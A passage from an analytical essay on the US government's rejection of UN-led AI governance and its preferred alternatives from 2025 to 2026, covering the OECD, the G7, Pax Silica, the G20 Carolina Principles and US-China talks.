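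The speech also left unclear how much the United States was rejecting. A State Department spokesperson told NBC News that in international bodies the country would "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values. This suggested that the government intended to take part, but it stayed away when the UN launched the dialogue on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

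At the Security Council meeting, Russia's delegate questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many seats there. But Russia, like China, wanted the UN as a whole to play a leading part in governing AI.

### The January withdrawals and the February vote

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations that the administration considered contrary to American interests. Of these, 31 were UN bodies, including the UN's climate treaty and its trade and development agency. AI was not the reason for the withdrawals, and the list did not include the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Scientific Panel or the UN Global Dialogue.

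The clearer decision on AI came on 12 February, when the General Assembly considered the secretary-general's list of 40 panel members. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

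The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection to the panel "as currently constituted" could have referred to its members, but the reasons she gave concerned the proper scope of the UN's work. Six months earlier, the United States had allowed the panel to be created by consensus with the same mandate.

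No NATO ally voted with the United States, and neither did Japan or South Korea. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and other countries including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. Ukraine joined that statement, but said it had abstained from the vote because the Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel's members to publish how they would handle evidence and disagreement, but did not criticise the panel's existence.

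Several American partners also worried about political influence on the panel. They asked for stronger safeguards, while Washington opposed the appointments.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Eight days after the vote, Kratsios led the American delegation at an AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had taken this position many times, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). This was broader than his statement at the Security Council, which rejected efforts by international bodies to assert control.

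In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also criticised the dialogue by name. He welcomed the summits' shift from "AI safety" to "AI action" and then "AI impact", though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He said too many forums, "such as the U.N.'s Global Dialogue on AI Governance", still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he warned against letting AI go the way of nuclear power. At that point the dialogue had held only its launch meeting, which the United States had not attended, so he had little evidence on which to judge it.

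The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as a step towards "real AI sovereignty". The administration meant that countries should run their own AI systems, preferably with American chips and models. Developing countries also invoke sovereignty at the UN, but often because they fear depending on a few foreign companies. At the Security Council, Somalia's president had warned of "digital colonialism" and Pakistan's defence minister of technological monopoly. An American export programme may reassure such governments about access to AI, but it does not obviously make them less dependent on foreign companies.

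The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Like the Paris statement a year earlier, the declaration was voluntary and non-binding, but it focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, which suited the administration better. The endorsement shows that the administration would still join China in supporting a broad multilateral text if it liked the contents and the text gave no institution authority over AI.

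### Geneva, July 2026

The first full session of the UN Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, represented the United States and spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Brookings describes this as participation "at the working level". Germany, by comparison, sent its minister for digital transformation.

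In Geneva, some other governments made statements closer to the American position than Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi would suggest. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, Indonesia's minister rejected a one-size-fits-all approach and summed up her country's view as "capacity before compliance". Chile's minister wanted governance that was "not born out of fear". The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the session, and Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first. Most other groups put safety first.

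The co-chairs' conclusions were less welcome to Washington. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one point of convergence was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

### How well the American case holds up

The charge of overreach does not fit what the panel has done so far. When it presented a preliminary report in Geneva, its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work on evidence. According to Brookings, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' capabilities. The bureaucracy is also small. In August 2025 the UN secretariat put the costs it could already estimate at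 $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding the meetings themselves.

However, a panel can influence policy without making policy recommendations. According to the report, by the time evidence of a harm is clear, it may be too late to act. A government that accepts this will tend to regulate earlier, which Kratsios opposes. He objects partly to the panel's likely conclusions, and limits on its mandate do not address that objection.

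The American worry about what these bodies could become is better supported. Costa Rica's delegate called them the first two pillars of "a new multilateral architecture" on AI. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, wants "comprehensive international frameworks". António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the Security Council that states must build "coherent global regulatory frameworks". A defender of the American position can reasonably argue that taking part now would lend authority to institutions whose supporters hope they will become regulators.

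But neither body could regulate American companies without further decisions by governments. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The more plausible danger for Washington is that other countries could write a UN "common understanding" into their own laws, as the EU drew on the OECD's privacy guidelines, and American companies would have to obey those laws abroad.

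Staying away does little to prevent this. Other states can outvote the United States in the General Assembly, as they did in February, so its influence there depends on negotiation. In 2024, American diplomats helped weaken the Global Digital Compact's wording on the UN's role by taking part in the talks. The advantage of refusing is that nobody can later say the United States agreed.

CSIS argues that the American position leaves a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. China has tried to benefit. Its vice foreign minister, speaking just before Kratsios at the Security Council, backed a central role for the UN and attacked technological barriers, a clear reference to American export controls. After the February vote, China urged the panel to make help for developing countries a "core issue", as most of those countries also want.

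The evidence that China has taken over the new bodies is weaker. A Canadian and a Filipino lead the panel, and ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue. China is also working on its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. CSIS also points out that the dialogue matters less in the near term without the support of the leading country in AI. American opposition may therefore give China more influence in a weaker forum.

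The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs are to seek the common understandings that the United States called unnecessary in 2025. American diplomats could negotiate the wording, dissociate themselves from it again or stay out of the talks. The Assembly can decide the future of both bodies at the session that opens in September 2027. The February vote suggests that the United States could not end them on its own.

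## What Washington supports instead at the OECD, the G7 and the G20 (2025 to 2026)

The second Trump administration has rejected the UN, but it has not turned back to the OECD. The United States remains in the OECD and the G7, and its officials still argue their case among allies. But it has made its most visible new proposals on AI in a coalition that it leads, at the G20 during its year as chair, and in direct talks with China. None of these proposals would give an institution authority over AI.

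### The AI Action Plan and "like-minded nations"

The administration published its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN (the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names) as bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. Without distinguishing between them, it objects that "too many of these efforts" have called for burdensome regulation, promoted un-American cultural agendas through vague "codes of conduct", or come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

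The plan does not link each complaint to a particular body, but some of the targets are easy to guess. The complaint about facial recognition is probably about the UN, since Kratsios had made the same complaint about the UN in 2020 and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. The complaint about codes of conduct is probably about the G7, whose code is the best-known international one on AI and drew heavily on pledges by American companies. So the passage also covers a complaint against American allies, although its heading names China.

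The plan calls for the United States to stay in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies, and for the State and Commerce departments to use the country's position there to promote American approaches to AI and counter authoritarian influence.

Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the passage changed the tone more than the policy. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he pointed out that the United States had long been sceptical of UN rules on AI and had proposed vague codes of its own, such as its declaration on military AI. His account is fair for American policy at the UN but fits the OECD less well. The first Trump administration called the OECD its preferred venue in 2019, and the second put it on the same list as the UN six years later.

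The plan also departs from the OECD by instructing NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The OECD had revised its AI Principles a year earlier partly to address misinformation.

The State Department took up the plan's language in September 2025, after Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, American diplomats said that Washington supported cooperation with "like-minded nations". In 2019 Kratsios had praised the OECD AI Principles as the work of "like-minded democracies". "Nations" is a broader term, and the administration has since chosen some partners that would not qualify as like-minded democracies.

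### Inside the OECD and the G7

Trump's first dispute with the OECD in his second term was about tax. On his first day back in office, he signed a memorandum notifying the organisation that its global tax deal had no force in the United States, according to BusinessDay. He kept the United States in the OECD, which was not among the organisations he ordered the government to quit in January 2026. That order left a review of other organisations open (Federal Register, 2026).

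Money for international organisations in general became scarcer. The Center for Global Development calculates that the administration asked Congress for about $1 billion in core funding for 25 organisations in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $4 billion for 74 in 2024, though it planned to add more organisations after its review.

The United States' continued membership in the OECD is weak evidence that it is enthusiastic about the organization's work on AI. Even if it dislikes much of that work, it has a good reason to stay, because it would lose its power to block Recommendations if it left.

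The OECD's most direct involvement with American AI companies is still the voluntary reporting framework it runs for the G7's Hiroshima Process. An updated version appeared in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Brookings reports that the update uses additional data sources and came with efforts to increase use of the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents. Companies' participation in the framework is not evidence of how much the US government values it.

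In the G7, the United States has accepted texts about using AI and argued against heavy regulation. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, it joined the other members in a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity that focused on adoption by governments and smaller businesses.

Kratsios was more moderate at the G7 technology ministers' meeting in Montréal that December than he had been at the UN. He told the ministers that governments should avoid "undue regulatory burdens", but also that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver the full benefits of AI. He said that rules protecting the public interest were needed to earn the trust that wide adoption depends on. He told Fox News that the White House wanted its allies to have "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities".

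Kratsios rejected international control at the UN but recommended national, sector-by-sector rules in Montréal, so it is hard to describe the American position as opposition to all regulation. The same preference for national rules reappeared in the G20 texts nine months later.

At Évian, France, in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about AI incidents. They also called for a safer digital space for children, with age-appropriate AI systems and compatible rules across advanced economies rather than isolated national ones. That is more international coordination than the administration's speeches suggest, although the cause is narrow and popular.

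The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, whose reporting framework had been updated a month earlier. Brookings does not attribute the omission to any government. It would suit the US administration, which had complained of "codes of conduct", but it could also reflect the priorities of France, the host.

### Pax Silica

The administration has been more willing to build its own coalition. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding founding declaration had 24 signatories by the end of the coalition's second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The ten new signatories included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries, among them Costa Rica and El Salvador.

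Kazakhstan is not a democracy, so countries evidently do not need to share a political system to join. Members did not have to turn against the UN either. Costa Rica had led the talks that created the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador was about to co-chair the dialogue's first session.

The summit also produced a joint statement on "AI opportunity", which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented it as a commitment to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes a speech in which Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed "the myth of AI global governance". His examples included the UN and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization but not the OECD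 or the G7.

Helberg had been more careful at an Atlantic Council event earlier that month. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

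At the summit, Helberg also argued for "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control all of its technology. In effect, the administration defends national sovereignty over AI rules while discouraging other countries from seeking it over AI hardware and software, which American companies sell.

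Pax Silica has produced little so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Experts convened by Brookings that month questioned what the coalition offers without a public plan. They also suggested that many signatories joined for reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The signatures on the AI statement may therefore reflect dependence on American technology as well as agreement with American policy.

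### The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios hosted the group's technology and commerce ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Yin Hejun, China's minister of science and technology, attended. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.

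Axios reports that administration officials were still debating at the time whether to create a new AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. In his address to the ministers, David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new AI regulator.

Technology executives took up much of the programme and disagreed with one another. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked governments to set up AI safety tests, Elon Musk attacked EU rules for inhibiting progress, and Mark Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on open-weight models, whose core components anyone can download. Kratsios argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

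The ministers agreed on two non-binding texts, a general statement and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*.

### The Carolina Principles and the OECD AI Principles

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* contain 24 points about research, commercialisation and adoption. They apply to emerging technologies in general and never mention AI by name. Compared with the ten headings of the OECD AI Principles, they look like this:

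| OECD AI Principles | Carolina Principles |
| --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Prosperity and opportunity "for all our peoples"; nothing on inequality or the natural environment |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for members' commitments to fundamental freedoms; nothing on democracy, discrimination or labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency in public funding, procurement and regulation; nothing on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
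| Robustness, security and safety | "Secure, reliable, trustworthy" deployment; risk management during supervised trials |
| Accountability of those who build and run AI | Accountability in government research funding |
| Investment in research and development | Much more detail, including blended public and private finance and routes from laboratory to market |
| A digital ecosystem for AI | Data and computing infrastructure; sharing results from discontinued projects |
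| A policy environment that helps innovation | Trials under relaxed rules, quicker permits and a preference for existing law |
| Skills and a fair transition for workers | Digital literacy and technical training; nothing on a fair transition |
| International co-operation and standards | Voluntary co-operation; international standards |

The Carolina Principles keep most of what the OECD asks of governments but drop most of what it asks of the people and companies that develop or use AI. In the clearest case, the OECD's transparency principle protects people who deal with AI systems, while the Carolina version applies to regulators, who should be transparent towards the companies they regulate. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the Carolina Principles.

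Some of the gaps follow from its purpose, since explainable AI is less relevant to a text that covers every emerging technology. The *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), which accompanies it, fills in a little of what is missing, with references to "risk-based" rules, "human-centric" innovation, privacy, and help for workers during "AI-driven transitions".

The statement also acknowledges "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". Those 2019 principles were drawn from the OECD's, and they include the duties missing from the Carolina text, which therefore remain part of an agreement that G20 governments have not repealed. But "acknowledges" is weaker than the wording G20 leaders used in 2023, when they reaffirmed their commitment to the same principles.

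The Carolina Principles discourage new regulation more than the OECD's principles do. The OECD asks governments to review their rules so that they encourage innovation and competition. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should use existing sector-specific rules where appropriate and confine new ones to problems that existing law "cannot adequately address". Regulators should also consider what would be lost by delaying a technology or doing without it. A government could still pass an AI law under these principles, but it would first have to explain what current law fails to cover.

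The G20 sentence on sovereignty has no counterpart among the ten OECD headings. In both G20 texts, ministers call on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, while adding that members may still join international discussions. This is close to what Kratsios told the UN, but now China and the EU have agreed to it. The provision on international discussions probably helped win their agreement, since it lets any member keep taking part in the UN Global Dialogue.

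Neither text includes the American request that members create no new AI regulators. Before the meeting, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) described the US approach as procedural, aimed more at preventing new bodies than at promoting preferred rules. Washington instead obtained many of its preferred ideas about rules but no promise about institutions.

CSIS concluded from Kratsios's 2025 speech at the Security Council that the administration meant to minimise the role of international bodies instead of leading in them. That still describes the administration's conduct at the UN fairly well, but in Chapel Hill the administration led an international body and negotiated a common text with its main rival.

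### What Canada and the EU accepted

According to Stan, Canada indicated before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The EU's difference with Washington shows mainly in its laws. Its binding AI Act was already in force, and the European Commission was enforcing a separate law on online platforms against ChatGPT. American officials had been criticising this approach for months. In Brussels in April, Helberg had warned that Europe was falling behind in technology and that this would take years to reverse.

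Both accepted the result all the same. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes a consensus reached despite political differences.

Canada gained frequent references to trust and "trustworthy" technology, but little on safety. The EU gave up little. It can argue that the AI Act fills gaps in older law, and the sovereignty sentence protects its right to regulate as much as the American right not to. The EU had also moved somewhat closer to the American view before the meeting, when it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

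The ministers' statement affirms that "free market competition" will let consumers decide which AI models suit them best, a line that is harder to reconcile with Chinese or European practice. Its supporters can point out that governments can still decide which models may enter the market, since the statement repeatedly defers to "applicable legal frameworks".

### Talks with China and Trump's speech in Shenzhen

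Three weeks later the administration made its most concrete proposal on AI security directly to China. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

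Trump's public remarks that week suggested the opposite. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

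Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The two are compatible if the administration's objection is to institutions, since a notification channel with China needs no secretariat and gives outsiders no power. The channel also resembles the cooperation on specific harms that Helberg had left open in June. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs no international guardrails. Neither the OECD nor the G7 could host the channel, because China belongs to neither, and the administration did not take the proposal to the UN.

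A day before the Chinese announcement, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the Security Council for much more. He called first for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then for ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then for a global alert system.

Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he then said he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation".

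The first version rejects strong rules anywhere, while the second rejects only international ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it matches Trump's language at the UN in September and the advice his officials had given other governments about national rules. In both versions, he went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

The United States invokes sovereignty in telling other governments to make their own AI policy, but it also uses chip controls to decide whom some of their data centres may serve. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two G20 members, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was intended to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has also argued that these broad export controls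 limit the country's ability to sell complete AI systems abroad. Such sales are the administration's main alternative to global governance.

### The Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) that their representatives discussed a draft declaration in Washington in early October. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a publication prepared for the meeting, lists support for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, among the themes.

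Expectations for the G20 summit in Miami have been modest. In July, diplomatic sources told the South China Morning Post that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi, as Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. The ministers have, however, agreed on an AI text that their leaders can endorse. If the leaders do so, the sentence on sovereignty would have the backing of presidents and prime ministers, but it would still not be binding.
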